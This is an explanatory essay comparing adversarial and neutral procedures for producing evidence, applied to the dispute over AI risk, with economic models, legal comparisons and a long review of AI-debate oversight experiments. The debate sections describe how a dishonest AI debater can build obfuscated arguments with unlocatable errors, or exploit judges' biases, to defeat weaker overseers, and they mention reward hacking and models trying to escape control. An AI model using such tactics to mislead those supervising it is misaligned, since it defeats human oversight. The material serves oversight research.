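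Che and Kartik measure the harm from a bad decision by the square of its distance from the truth. Without a study, the researcher expects a harm of 2, which is 1 for her own uncertainty plus 1 for the square of her disagreement with the government. With a study, she expects 0.75, which is 0.5 for the remaining uncertainty plus 0.25 for the square of the remaining disagreement, so the study is worth 1.25 to her. A researcher who agreed with the government would expect the harm to fall from 1 to 0.5. The study would be worth only 0.5 to him, so he would put less effort into it.

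Che and Kartik call the extra incentive a persuasion motive. Before the study, the researcher expects a result around 1 that will bring the government closer to her view, while the government expects a result around 0 that will bring her closer to its view. These expectations make both sides keener to see the evidence.

Wanting a particular decision does not have this effect by itself. Che and Kartik also consider an adviser who wants stricter rules than the government does, whatever the truth is. The table shows how much the same study would be worth to five advisers if its result were public.

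| Adviser's guess about the danger | Extra strictness the adviser wants, whatever the truth | Value of the study to the adviser |
|---|---|---|
| 0, like the government's | None | 0.50 |
| 0, like the government's | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | None | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.25 |
| −1 | 1 | 0.25 |

The adviser in the second row resembles a hired lobbyist who privately shares the government's view of the facts. He wants to change the government's position but doesn't expect the study to do so on average, so he values it no more than a neutral adviser would. The adviser in the fourth row wants stricter rules and expects the evidence to support them, so he searches hardest. The adviser in the last row also wants stricter rules but expects the evidence to count against them, so he has the weakest reason to search. On this account, a sincere advocate makes a better researcher than a hired one, unless the hired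 one has a reward like those in Tirole's model.

### What sincere advocates keep to themselves

A sincere advocate may still hide results. Suppose the researcher sees her result in private, and the government thinks there is a 60% chance that she has one. If she says nothing, the government suspects that she is hiding a low number and lowers its estimate from 0 to about −0.2. A result she can show protects her from this suspicion, which gives her another reason to search. Che and Kartik call this reason avoiding prejudice, and it raises the value of the study to her from 1.25 to at least 1.69.

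She will hide any result between about −2.4 and −0.4. If the result is −1, the government would move to −0.5 if it knew. The researcher now thinks the best choice is 0, so she keeps quiet and the government chooses −0.2, which she prefers. But if the result is −3, she publishes it, because it changes her own mind too. She now thinks the best choice is −1, and the government will get closer to that if it knows the result. Sincere advocates in this model disclose evidence strong enough to convince them and hide evidence that is only mildly unfavourable to their position. The government would expect about a third of results to fall in the range she hides.

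The more an adviser disagrees with the decision-maker, the more effort he puts into finding evidence and the less of it he reveals. If the amount of searching were fixed, the best adviser would be one who agreed with the decision-maker. But Che and Kartik prove that when searching takes effort, some disagreement is better than none, because an adviser who disagrees slightly hides almost nothing but tries noticeably harder. They don't prove that more disagreement is always better. If decision-makers tend to dismiss results far from their existing beliefs, an adviser with extreme views expects to be ignored and has less reason to search.

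Che and Kartik's model has only one adviser. An opponent might undo some of the harm by publishing what the adviser hid, as in Milgrom and Roberts' argument, but only if the opponent has found it too. As evidence from outside the model, Che and Kartik report a simple regression in which U.S. Supreme Court majority opinions were longer when more judges dissented. Judges who expect disagreement may work harder to persuade, but a long opinion may just have more objections to answer, and length is a crude measure of effort.

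Advocates work this hard only if they have someone to persuade. If the government let the researcher set the rules herself, the study would be worth 0.5 to her instead of 1.25, because she could act on her own guess without convincing anybody. Che and Kartik call this complacency. A company that decides for itself whether its AI model is safe enough to release similarly has less reason to look for evidence that would convince an outsider.

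### How well the models fit AI risk

Tirole's model requires three possible decisions and an advocate for each alternative to the status quo. A government that can restrict AI, deregulate it or leave the law alone fits the model if the skeptics want to repeal something. If there is little to repeal, the skeptics want the status quo, and the model no longer fits. An advocate for the status quo wins whenever the other side fails to make its case, so he can often win without searching for evidence.

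With the same numbers as before (x = 0.4 and K = 1), the government would keep the status quo 60% of the time if the skeptic did nothing and 76% of the time if he searched. Searching costs him 1, so to make it worthwhile, somebody would have to pay him 6.25 each time the status quo survived, or 4.75 on average. It is much cheaper to ask him to search only after the concerned camp has found something. Beniers and colleagues describe an older model by Julio Rotemberg and Garth Saloner in which a firm's sales department looks for reasons to launch a new product, and its production department looks for reasons against the launch only if sales has found reasons for it.

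This gives the concerned camp a reason to search first and harder, and the skeptics' research would then be a response to theirs. Stephenson, a legal scholar, makes a related point about officials in *Information Acquisition* (2011), a study of how public institutions produce knowledge. Demanding stronger evidence before an official may act can make her research harder if she dislikes the status quo, but it gives her no reason to do research if she likes the status quo and can keep it by doing nothing. If the demand is too strict, even an official who dislikes the status quo may give up.

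The models also assume that advocates earn their rewards in particular ways. A campaign group whose donors give more when a law passes has something close to a decision-based reward. A tenured professor who writes about AI keeps his salary whichever way the government decides, so Che and Kartik's model fits him better than Tirole's. Other advocates may earn money or attention from donors or readers just for taking a side, regardless of what the government decides or what evidence they find. Such a reward gives them no reason to search, so any research they do comes from their own wish to know or to persuade.

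Che and Kartik also assume that the audience can check the evidence, and their result can reverse if the audience can't. Stephenson considers a scientist who favours regulation and reports to a more conservative policymaker. If the policymaker can't verify the report, he will discount it, and more heavily the further apart their views are. A scientist who expects him to ignore even the direst report has no reason to put effort into research. Disagreement about AI risk should therefore encourage tests that other people can repeat, and discourage work that an audience that disagrees would have to take on trust.

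In Stephenson's most favorable case, the two sides disagree only while the evidence is thin. His example is an agency and a legislature that would both ban a chemical if it caused cancer and both leave it alone if it didn't, but disagree about what to do until they know. The agency then has a strong incentive to find out. Some of the AI dispute may be similar, since the camps could in principle agree on what to do about a model that had demonstrably tried to escape human control. But where they disagree about whether a result would show such an attempt, more research would not resolve the disagreement.

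### When someone can pay for the findings themselves

Tirole concedes that his advocates lose their advantage if a decision-maker can reward evidence directly. A nonpartisan investigator paid K/x for each piece of evidence, or 2.5 in the example, would be willing to search on both sides. Her pay would average 2, the same as the total for two advocates, and she would have no reason to hide a finding that cancelled out another.

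Tirole admits he overstates how rare direct rewards for evidence are. People close to a decision remember who made a good case as well as who won, and that affects careers. Scientists, for example, can earn publications and jobs with results that no government acts on. A funder who can judge the quality of AI safety research could pay for good experiments whichever camp they helped. Stephenson thinks rewarding the quantity or quality of evidence would usually be better than the indirect methods, but is sometimes infeasible. The funder has to recognise good evidence, and lay people often can't.

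Other economists disagree about how much partisanship helps. *Partisan Advocates*, an article in the *Bulletin of Economic Research*, extends Dewatripont and Tirole's model to contracts that reward the information provided as well as the decision. It finds that partisan agents still cost less than impartial ones, and that the decision-maker prefers partisan advocates to other arrangements. But Dur, studying political advisers who can manipulate information, reports that competition makes them less willing to produce it. Tirole's model contains one possible reason. An advocate who finds evidence for A faces a 40% chance that the other side will cancel it. If her reward doesn't rise to offset that risk, she will search less than she would without an opponent.

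## Whether rebuttal exposes claims the audience cannot check

Rebuttal can help an audience judge an argument about AI risk even when no document would settle it. Suppose an essay argues for catastrophe in twelve steps and a reader can't judge the whole chain. A skeptic attacks the step she thinks is weakest, and the author defends it. The reader now has to judge one step instead of twelve. This can work even when both sides have the same evidence and have disclosed all of it, so rebuttal is a separate mechanism from disclosure.

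### One step instead of the whole case

The idea entered AI research as a way to supervise machines that know more than their supervisors. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a game in which two AI systems answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which system said the most true and useful things, and each system tries to win. Their central claim is that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", though they add that whether this holds in a particular setting is an empirical question.

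In an example from "AI Safety via Debate", Alice and Bob debate where the judge should go on vacation. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that the expedited service takes only two weeks. They never discuss the beaches or the weather. They follow one of a huge number of possible lines of argument, but if both are strong debaters, the judge can learn something about all the others from it, because either debater would have switched to a better reply if there had been one.

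Another of their examples, given here with small figures, uses prime numbers. Alice claims there are 173 primes between 1 and 1,024, when there are 172. The judge can't count them all, but he can add, and he can check whether a single number is prime. The rules make Alice split her total between the two halves of the range, and she says 97 for the lower half and 76 for the upper half. The true figures are 97 and 75, so Bob challenges the upper half, and Alice has to split her 76 in the same way. A false total always leaves at least one false half, so Bob can follow the error down. After ten splits the range contains one number, and the judge checks it. Twenty splits would be enough for a range of a million.

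Irving and colleagues prove that perfect debaters could settle a very large class of problems in this way before a judge with limited computing time. They treat the proof as an analogy and don't expect people or real AI systems to match it. The judge must also be able to check the last claim in dispute. If two debaters argue about whether a coin landed heads and nobody shows the judge the coin, the judge learns nothing. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) models such games formally and acknowledges that misleading arguments may let a compelling lie defeat the correct answer.

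### Two advisers against one

Researchers have tested the proposal on judges who know less than the advocates. They usually compare a debate with a single adviser, who argues for whichever of two answers the experimenters assign. The adviser is right half the time, but the judge doesn't know when. A reader who follows only one camp on AI risk, with no idea whether it is right, is in much the same position.

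In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had large language models (LLMs) debate questions about science-fiction stories. The advocates had the full text, but the judges could not read it. A software tool marked each quotation that matched the story. Each debate ran for three rounds and at most 900 words.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose questions on which people already had strong opinions. They took 121 factual claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against journal articles. They recruited 68 judges, half of whom held mainstream views about the pandemic and half of whom doubted those views. The AI advocates could cite sources, and the judges could question the advocates.

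*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used ten scientific and technological developments that few members of the public know about, such as mirror life. Across five versions of the experiment, 507 people each judged one session. The debaters were two copies of a more capable model, Claude Opus 4.5, and each wrote up to 100 words a turn.

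Each pair of percentages in the table gives the judges' accuracy without advice, then with it. Guessing would score 50%.

| Experiment | Judges | One adviser | Two opposed advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | People | 60% → 78% | 60% → 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | AI models | 48% → 54% | 48% → 76% |
| Rahman and colleagues | People | 61% → 60% | 63% → 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | People | 51% → 49% | 41% → 58% |

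The human judges in Khan and colleagues' study came close to the full-information belief. In earlier work, people who could read the stories scored 89%, though Khan and colleagues think such readers could score higher on the questions in their study.

The improvement Carro and colleagues report is statistically significant but weaker than it looks. The judges started below chance and ended only eight points above it, so part of the rise may come from an unlucky start. Two other groups read debates before discussing them. One went from 52% to 63% and the other from 50% to 54%, and neither gain was significant after correction for the number of tests.

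In Rahman and colleagues' study, when a judge had the right answer and a lone adviser argued for the wrong one, the judge still had the right answer at the end in only 49% of sessions. Judges with mainstream views were 15 points more accurate after a debate than after hearing one adviser. For judges who doubted the mainstream view, the gap was about 5 points and not significant, so it remains unclear whether a second advocate helped them. More troubling, when Carro and colleagues told an AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4, to hold a false general belief about the topic, its accuracy fell from 13% to 8% after it read both sides, while the accuracy of copies with a true belief rose slightly. An AI told to hold a belief is a poor stand-in for a person, but the result shows that hearing two opposed cases can entrench a judge's existing view.

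The lone adviser is also a weak point of comparison. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that an adviser who must defend an answer it would not endorse may do artificially badly. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) looked separately at cases in which the adviser argued for the answer it thought correct. The adviser was right on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task, but judges were about equally convinced whether it was right or wrong. When the adviser had an opponent, judges were much better at noticing its mistakes, but believed it somewhat less often when it was right.

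Kenton and colleagues also tested whether debate helps more than no advice, using AI models as judges on nine tasks, including reading comprehension, mathematics, logic and questions about images. Judges did better with debate than with the lone adviser in every task. When the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see, every judge except the weakest also did better with debate than with no advice. In the other tasks, where judges had the same material as the debaters, debate helped little or not at all. Judges who could read the article did better than judges who heard a debate about it.

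### Whether the replies do the work

Two advocates may help just because they bring more information, as in the disclosure argument, even if rebuttal adds nothing. Kenton and colleagues tested this indirectly by cutting their debates from three rounds to one, which removed rebuttal because the debaters wrote their opening statements at the same time. The judges' accuracy did not change significantly. Khan and colleagues found the same with their science-fiction stories, and being able to question the debaters did not help their human judges. When those judges chose the wrong answer after a debate, the most common cause was that the honest debater had argued weakly, usually by picking poor quotations.

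These results suggest that most of the gain came from two sets of checked quotations. Rebuttal may still have contributed, because a debater who knows the opposing answer can attack it in an opening statement.

Replies appear to matter more when the judge is weak. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports on AI systems trained with another AI's verdicts as the reward. A deliberately weakened judge worked best when it saw an answer, a critic's reply and the first system's response to the critic. It did worse without the response, and worst with the answer alone. With all three statements, training under the weak judge nearly matched the accuracy achieved under a stronger judge that saw only two.

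But a weak judge may also find an adversarial exchange hard to follow. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI advisers resolved their disagreement step by step instead of debating it. For one pair of advisers, this format beat debate by about 6% with the weakest judge and lost to it by about 3% to 4% with stronger ones. The paper's proposed explanation is that a weak judge can check an agreement reached in stages more easily than it can decide between two sophisticated arguments. A lay audience listening to specialists on AI risk is probably closer to the weak judge, but nobody has run this comparison with such an audience.

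### When the advocates become more persuasive

Khan and colleagues made their advocates more persuasive by having them write several drafts of an argument and letting another model pick the most convincing one. AI judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as lone advisers did. The extra skill helped debaters more when they were defending the correct answer, but it helped lone advisers more when they were defending the wrong one, perhaps because the advisers' training had already made them good at telling the truth and left them more to learn about deception.

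Kenton and colleagues tested five debaters of different strength and found the same tendency, but it was small and appeared mainly when the judge depended on the debaters for information. Debaters' skill made little difference when the judge had the same material they did. Rahman and colleagues and Carro and colleagues didn't vary the advocates' skill this way.

In those experiments, a persuasive argument could win because it was better. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, separated persuasion from evidence by giving both sides the same facts. They generated 68 debates about four detective stories with known culprits. In most of the debates, they rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a bias, by repeating an early impression, adding words, using jargon or reasoning fallaciously. Each of 369 people judged one debate. The rewriting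 moved judges about 8.6 percentage points towards the slanted side, whether or not it was right. Only 30% of participants identified the slanted side, and they chose it 48% of the time, against 63% for the others.

Liu and colleagues present this as a weakness that persists even though an opponent can respond. Their method doesn't quite test that. They rewrote only the slanted side's speeches and left the opponent's unchanged, so the opponent never answered the slanted version. A live opponent could have pointed out the fallacy or translated the jargon. They also kept only rewritten debates that had moved at least one AI judge towards the slanted side, which makes the effect larger than it would be for average slanted writing. They found that judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But it spoke first in two of the stories and second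 in the other two, so the difference may come from the stories rather than the speaking order.

Mill wanted to hear arguments from people who believe them, and research on AI debate offers some support for this. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that models persuaded judges best when they defended what they believed, which fits Irving and colleagues' claim about lying. But the models sometimes wrote more elaborate and higher-quality arguments when they defended the opposite view.

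### Errors that nobody can find

To refute a false argument, a debater has to find the error in it. Barnes and Christiano tested the debate proposal with human debaters and judges in 2020 and reported the results in *Debate update*. According to *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), their questions were mostly counterintuitive physics puzzles. Barnes and Christiano fixed several problems but not the one they called obfuscated arguments, which is that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. In the summary of their post, available as audio in BlueDot's *Debate Update*, they write that they have no fix for this.

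Prime numbers illustrate this too. Suppose Alice claims that a certain 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two 300-digit primes. She divides the numbers that could be its smaller factor into a million ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Exactly one of these million claims is false. Bob can use the fast Miller–Rabin test to show that the number is not prime, but the test doesn't reveal its factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them. Bob therefore knows that Alice is wrong, but neither of them knows which claim is false. When Alice was counting primes up to 1,024, Bob could work out the true count for each half and trace the error. Here he can only guess, with a one-in-a-million chance of being right.

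The judge has no good rule for deciding who wins when Bob insists that Alice's long argument contains an error but can't locate it. If the judge always sides with Alice, long false arguments will win. If he always sides with Bob, Bob can defeat any long argument, including a correct one.

Debaters can't simply avoid long arguments. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a computation that is short for an AI system may be impossibly long when written out in steps a human can judge, so the debaters have to split the problem into parts and examine only some of them. As a result, according to the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), a dishonest debater can use a strategy that takes little computation, while an honest opponent has to solve a hard problem to answer it.

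Ordinary arguments have a milder version of the same imbalance. Aaron Scher needed about a dozen words to give TVW's viewers his version of the survey median, but correcting it requires quoting the survey question and explaining what it counted besides extinction. If an advocate makes ten such claims in two minutes, an opponent with the same time cannot answer them all, and the audience may take the unanswered ones as conceded. Khan and colleagues and Carro and colleagues avoided this problem by giving both debaters the same short word limit, but a word limit cannot make rebutting a claim as easy as making it.

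An argument can also be weak when each of its steps is likely to be true. If the essay's twelve steps are independent and each is 95% likely to be true, there is about a 54% chance that all twelve are true. A skeptic who attacks any one step will probably lose, and a reader who sees only that exchange will think better of the whole essay than she should.

### Estimating instead of pointing

In the main theoretical reply, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), one debater still breaks the problem into smaller claims, but the opponent now estimates how likely each claim is to be true instead of having to find the false one.

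Suppose the first debater makes 100 claims, one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. The estimator gives each claim a 99% chance of being true, which allows for about one error in total. To gain much, the first debater would have to name a claim whose estimate is badly wrong. But it doesn't know which claim is false, so it can only point to claims that look true, for which 99% is nearly right. The first debater therefore no longer gains an advantage from an error that neither debater can find.

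This works only for problems that can be split up so that, roughly, small errors in the estimates don't change the overall answer. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), which proposes a further protocol, describes the 2025 result as limited to such problems. The twelve-step essay doesn't meet this condition, because its conclusion has a 54% chance of holding if each step is 95% likely and an 89% chance if each is 99% likely. Few readers could tell whether 95% or 99% is the better estimate for a claim about future AI systems. An argument that rests on several independent reasons, each sufficient on its own, is less sensitive to one bad estimate.

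The theory also assumes that training rewards debaters for accurate estimates. A human advocate may gain more from sounding certain, and the audience usually can't penalise an overconfident estimate about an event that hasn't happened.

### What carries over to AI risk

The accuracy figures don't transfer to AI risk, because the experimenters could mark each judge right or wrong, and nobody can yet do that for a forecast of catastrophe. The 88% accuracy doesn't show that 88% of people who hear both camps will reach the right belief about extinction.

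Khan and colleagues expect useful debates to rest on evidence that the judge can verify. Without their quotation tool, a debater with the wrong answer could have invented a different story in which that answer was right. In some of the AI dispute, an opponent can also quote a text to show what a survey asked, what a company's test measured or what Steven Pinker predicted in 2022, and rebuttal should work fairly well on such claims. Neither camp can check a forecast this way, because the outcome is not yet known.

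Carro and colleagues' experiment is closer to this situation, because the debaters had no privileged access to the answers and the topics were unfamiliar. The judges' confidence was also a less reliable guide to accuracy. Their verdicts given with at least 75% confidence were right 74% of the time, compared with 94% in Khan and colleagues' debates without questions from the judge, though the two studies used somewhat different confidence scales.

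The judges in these experiments also faced a different kind of question from the audience for the AI dispute. They chose between two answers, one of which was correct, whereas that audience needs a probability. Rahman and colleagues measured something close to this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a judge's stated confidence and the result, so a lower score is better. Judges scored 0.231 after a debate and 0.335 after hearing a lone adviser. Someone who always said 50% would score 0.25, so the judges did only slightly better than that after a debate and worse after hearing a lone adviser.

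Rebuttal can still move an argument forward without settling it. A reader who accepts Alexander's reply to Pinker, that his own case needs no theory of intelligence, can set that question aside and focus on whether progress will stop just short of human ability, although neither man can show her a passage that answers that last question.

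## Opposed advocates or a judge who investigates: the comparison from law

The judges in the debate experiments listened to advocates and at most asked them questions. In much of continental Europe, by contrast, the judge directs the search for evidence and questions witnesses herself, which lawyers call an inquisitorial procedure. People who are tired of both camps on AI risk may want a similar neutral official to find the answer. Lawyers have argued for more than a century about whether such an official gets closer to the truth than a judge who hears two opposed sides.

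### One stabbing in two courts

Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973) invented a criminal case for the experiment in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*. Two friends, Adams and Zemp, had begun to gamble heavily together and met at a tavern to talk. Zemp knocked Adams to the floor and threw an object towards him. Adams stabbed Zemp in the stomach with a piece of glass. The court has to decide whether Adams used more force than self-defence allows.

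Suppose the barman saw the fight. In *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision*, the legal scholar Mirjan Damaska describes how each kind of court would hear him. In an American court, he testifies for the side that calls him. Its lawyer has often gone through his story with him beforehand, and asks narrow questions that bring out the parts that help its case. The other side's lawyer then cross-examines him, to make him look unreliable or to get something useful out of him. The judge can ask her own questions, but she knows little about the case in advance, and a higher court may reverse the judgment if she intervenes too much.

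In a continental court, the barman is neither side's witness. The judge has read a file that summarizes what each potential witness knows. She asks him to tell the story in his own words, interrupting only to help him along, and then questions him herself. The lawyers can ask about anything she missed, but usually little is left, and a long examination by them might suggest that she had done her job badly. A lawyer who rehearsed the barman's testimony with him would come close to committing a crime. Both lawyers give one-sided summaries only at the end, and the defence speaks last.

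Experts follow the same pattern. If Zemp sued Adams in the United States for his medical costs, each side could hire its own surgeon to testify about the wound. Timmerbeil, who compares expert witnesses in the two countries, notes that court experts play an important role in German civil cases. He also notes that Germany has no pre-trial discovery, the American process in which each side can demand documents and testimony from the other.

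The two systems are closer in practice than this suggests. Diamond and Zeisel, reviewing a book of courtroom experiments by Thibaut and Walker, point out that European lawyers also oppose each other, and that in both systems the lawyers suggest most of the evidence and the judge decides whether to admit it. The systems differ more in who asks the questions.

### What each procedure has in its favour

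The legal philosopher Lon Fuller distrusted a judge who has to investigate. She needs some theory of the case before she can ask useful questions, and she may then give more weight to answers that fit it. Fuller described this as judging "too swiftly in terms of the familiar". Opposed lawyers supply two readings of the facts, so the judge can hear both before she forms her own. In *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* (1978), Fuller also cared about giving the parties a chance to present proofs and reasoned arguments to the person who decides.

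John Langbein argued in 1985 that German civil courts do better because judges, not the parties, gather the facts. Neither side coaches the witnesses or shops for a friendly expert. The evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore had called cross-examination the greatest legal engine ever invented for discovering truth, a claim Langbein called "nothing more than an article of faith". Bryant quotes this remark in *Justice and Advantage in Civil Procedure* before questioning Langbein's case. Other scholars disputed Langbein's description of German courts, and the debate continued in law reviews for several years.

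Damaska accepts Fuller's worry about early theories but adds that lawyers can damage a witness's testimony. A barman who rehearses with a lawyer may fill gaps in his memory with what the lawyer seems to want, and later mistake the additions for things he saw. Cross-examination can also make a reliable witness look doubtful.

The economist Gordon Tullock objected that much of the money spent on an adversarial case goes towards the wrong result. *Common law versus civil law*, a 2008 blog post, quotes his calculation. If each side pays for 45% of the resources in an American case and the government pays for the other 10%, then 55% go towards the correct result and 45% towards the wrong one. He supposes that the government would supply 90% under an inquisitorial procedure. If the parties split the remaining 10% equally, only 5% would go towards the wrong result.

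Tullock's count fits cases where one side is simply wrong, but it fits the ten-findings example badly, because the audience there needed both camps' findings. Money a camp spends finding true evidence isn't wasted just because the other camp has more. That reasoning doesn't cover money spent making weak evidence look strong. Zywicki, a law professor who reviewed Tullock's work, found his case against the adversary system stronger than his case against law made by judges.

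Parisi, in *Rent-Seeking Through Litigation*, treats adversarial and inquisitorial procedure as two ends of a scale and asks how much litigants spend at each point. In a simple contest, suppose Adams and Zemp are fighting over $100,000, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. Each does best by spending $25,000, because every dollar beyond that adds less than a dollar to his expected winnings. Together they spend half of the amount in dispute, and each still has an even chance of winning. If the judge's own inquiry determined half of each side's chance, each would spend only $12,500.

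Arguing for a side can also bias a lawyer's own judgment. Spamann (2019), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, randomly assigned law students to represent one side of a legal argument. Within 40 minutes, their predictions showed a substantial bias towards their own side, and an intervention did not remove it. *The Adversarial Bias*, a 2025 review article, suggests that the role also distorts how people interpret evidence and what they believe. Spamann's results suggest that some of the sincerity Mill valued in advocates comes from having taken a side, so an advocate's p(doom) may partly reflect how long they have been defending it.

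### Who loses when nobody can prove anything

In *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (1998), the economist Hyun Song Shin compares hearing two opposed parties with having an arbitrator investigate for himself. He finds the adversarial procedure strictly better even when the arbitrator is, on average, as well informed as the parties, so its advantage doesn't depend on advocates working harder or knowing more. It is better because the arbitrator can use the burden of proof, the rule that determines which side loses if the evidence does not settle the question.

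In a simplified example, a regulator has to decide whether an AI model is safe, and half of all such models are. If the model is safe, the developer can prove it 80% of the time. If it is dangerous, an outside critic can prove it 20% of the time. Neither shows evidence that hurts its own side. The alternative is an investigator who finds the truth 50% of the time, the average of those two rates, and otherwise has to guess.

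The regulator gets no proof from either advocate in half of all cases. In 10% of cases the model is safe but the developer couldn't prove it (0.5 × 0.2), and in 40% it is dangerous but the critic couldn't prove it (0.5 × 0.8). When neither side has proof, the model is therefore dangerous four times out of five, and the regulator should reject it.

| Procedure | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|
| Investigator who guesses when she finds nothing | 25% |
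| Two advocates, with a coin toss if neither has proof | 25% |
| Two advocates, with the burden of proof on the critic | 40% |
| Two advocates, with the burden of proof on the developer | 10% |

The advantage comes entirely from placing the burden on the better-informed side. A regulator who assigns the burden by coin toss does no better than the investigator, and one who places it on the less-informed side does much worse. If the developer and the critic were equally well informed, she could infer nothing from silence, and the two procedures would do equally well in this example.

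An earlier version of the article (Shin 1996) attributes the result to increasing returns, meaning that improving a party's information becomes more valuable the better informed that party already is. This is not true of the arbitrator. In the example, raising the developer's chance of having proof from 0 to 20% leaves wrong decisions at 40%, because he still knows no more than the critic. Raising it from 20% to 40% cuts wrong decisions to 30%. For the investigator, every extra 20 points cuts wrong decisions by 10 points.

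Where the burden of proof should fall also depends on how common dangerous models are. Skeptics and the concerned camp disagree about that, so they can both accept Shin's argument and still put the burden on opposite sides. Suppose 95% of models are safe. Among all models, 19% are now safe but the developer can't show it, and 4% are dangerous but the critic can't expose them. A regulator who only wants to be right as often as possible should let the unproven models through, because she will then be wrong 4% of the time instead of 19%. But those mistakes all release dangerous models, so keeping the burden on the developer still makes sense if releasing a dangerous model does at least 4.75 times as much harm as holding back a safe one.

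An audience that only wants an accurate belief doesn't rule against anyone, but it can draw the same inference. If 95% of models are safe and neither side proves anything, the audience should raise its probability that a model is dangerous from 5% to about 17% (4 ÷ 23).

People may not reason this way. In *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, Block and Parker (2000) studied cases in which the decisive facts never came out, and found that decision-makers did not draw the inference Shin had proposed. Those in the adversarial procedure tended more than the others to divide the money at stake equally. An equal split is close to the coin toss in the example, so it loses the advantage of the adversarial procedure. The receivers in Sheth's experiment made a similar mistake when they read too little into a blank message.

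### Judges who expect guilt

Fuller's claim about open minds is easier to test than Shin's model, and Thibaut, Walker and Lind tested it in 1972. They wrote fifty short statements about a tavern fight, half suggesting that the defendant had acted lawfully and half that he had not. College students acted as judges. The researchers led half of these judges to expect guilt by first reading them cases in which most of the defendants' actions were unlawful. Some judges heard all fifty statements from one student, and others heard them from two students at tables marked "prosecution" and "defense".

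The format made no significant difference for judges who had not been given an expectation beforehand. Judges who expected guilt convicted more often when one person presented everything, and the gap was widest after they had heard only the incriminating statements. Diamond and Zeisel suggest that listeners discount what a known partisan tells them but are less critical of a presenter who seems balanced.

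Damaska doubts that this experiment shows much about finding the truth. The student judges took every statement as true, and nobody questioned a witness, so the hearing resembled closing arguments more than the presentation of evidence. The researchers also had no correct verdict for comparison, so the judges who followed their expectation might have been right.

The full-information belief partly answers this objection. Every judge heard the same fifty statements, so the verdicts of judges without a planted expectation offer a rough standard, and the two-presenter format brought the other judges' verdicts closer to it. But the planted expectations were only minutes old. Someone who has believed for years that AI will kill everyone, or that the idea is absurd, may be harder to move.

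### Lawyers with the facts against them

Lind and colleagues then studied the search for evidence by asking 104 first-year law students to act as lawyers in the case of Adams and Zemp. Each student could buy facts in five rounds, and each fact cost more than the one before. The researchers told half the students that their pay depended partly on winning for their client, and told the others to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision. They also controlled how many of the facts favoured the student's side.

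| Facts that favoured the student's side | Average bought by students working for a client | Average bought by students helping the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 26.0 | 20.3 |
| 50% | 21.0 | 22.6 |
| 75% | 18.3 | 23.0 |

Students working for a client bought significantly more facts than the other students only when the evidence was against their client. Those with a strong case bought fewer, although that difference was not statistically significant.

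The students then chose which facts to pass on to the judge. Those helping the judge passed on almost exactly the mixture they had found, while those working for a client left out nearly everything unfavourable. Lind and colleagues combined the students into pairs to see what a judge would have received.

| Balance of the facts the pair found | Two students helping the judge | One working for a client, one helping the judge | Two opposed students |
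|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 50–50 | 60–40 | 50–50 |
| 25–75 | 25–75 | 33–67 | 36–64 |
| 75–25 | – | 88–12 | – |

In the middle column, the first number is the share that favoured the student working for a client. The distortion in the last column comes from how long each side searched. Among opposed students, the one with the weak case bought about 27.5 facts, a quarter of which helped her, so she had about 7 to show. The one with the strong case stopped at 17, three-quarters of which helped him, so he had about 13. That gives a balance of about 35–65, very close to what the experiment found. The arrangements did not differ reliably in how many different facts reached the judge.

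Lind and colleagues see a benefit in adversarial investigation. The first facts anyone finds may be unrepresentative by chance, and the side that seems weaker will keep searching, whereas two neutral investigators pass on whatever error is in their sample. But if the first facts were representative, the judge underestimates the stronger side. A reader who sees the two AI camps produce roughly equal amounts of evidence can't tell whether the evidence is balanced or one camp has searched longer. She would need to know how many studies each camp ran and which ones it published.

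Diamond and Zeisel doubt that real lawyers behave like the students, who had only one case to win or lose. A busy lawyer might drop a weak case and work on a better one. Campaigners can likewise move to another topic when the evidence goes against them, and nobody then searches for evidence that might have helped their side.

Students working for a client also passed on slightly more facts unfavourable to that client when they expected a partisan opponent. Lind and colleagues think these students may have mistaken unfavourable facts for favourable ones. Diamond and Zeisel suggest that the students expected the opponent to bring the facts out anyway and preferred to mention them first.

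The researchers also measured which procedure people prefer. Diamond and Zeisel report that students in the United States, England, France and Germany all preferred opposed advocates, even though French and German courts work differently. These preferences don't show which procedure is more accurate, but they matter to anyone who wants both AI camps to accept a neutral panel's findings.

### What the better procedure depends on

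In other models, neither procedure is better in general. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) describes a trade-off between well-informed parties and a neutral judge. In its model, an adversarial court bases its estimate on the difference between the most favourable pieces of evidence from each side, while an inquisitorial court averages a sample of the evidence.

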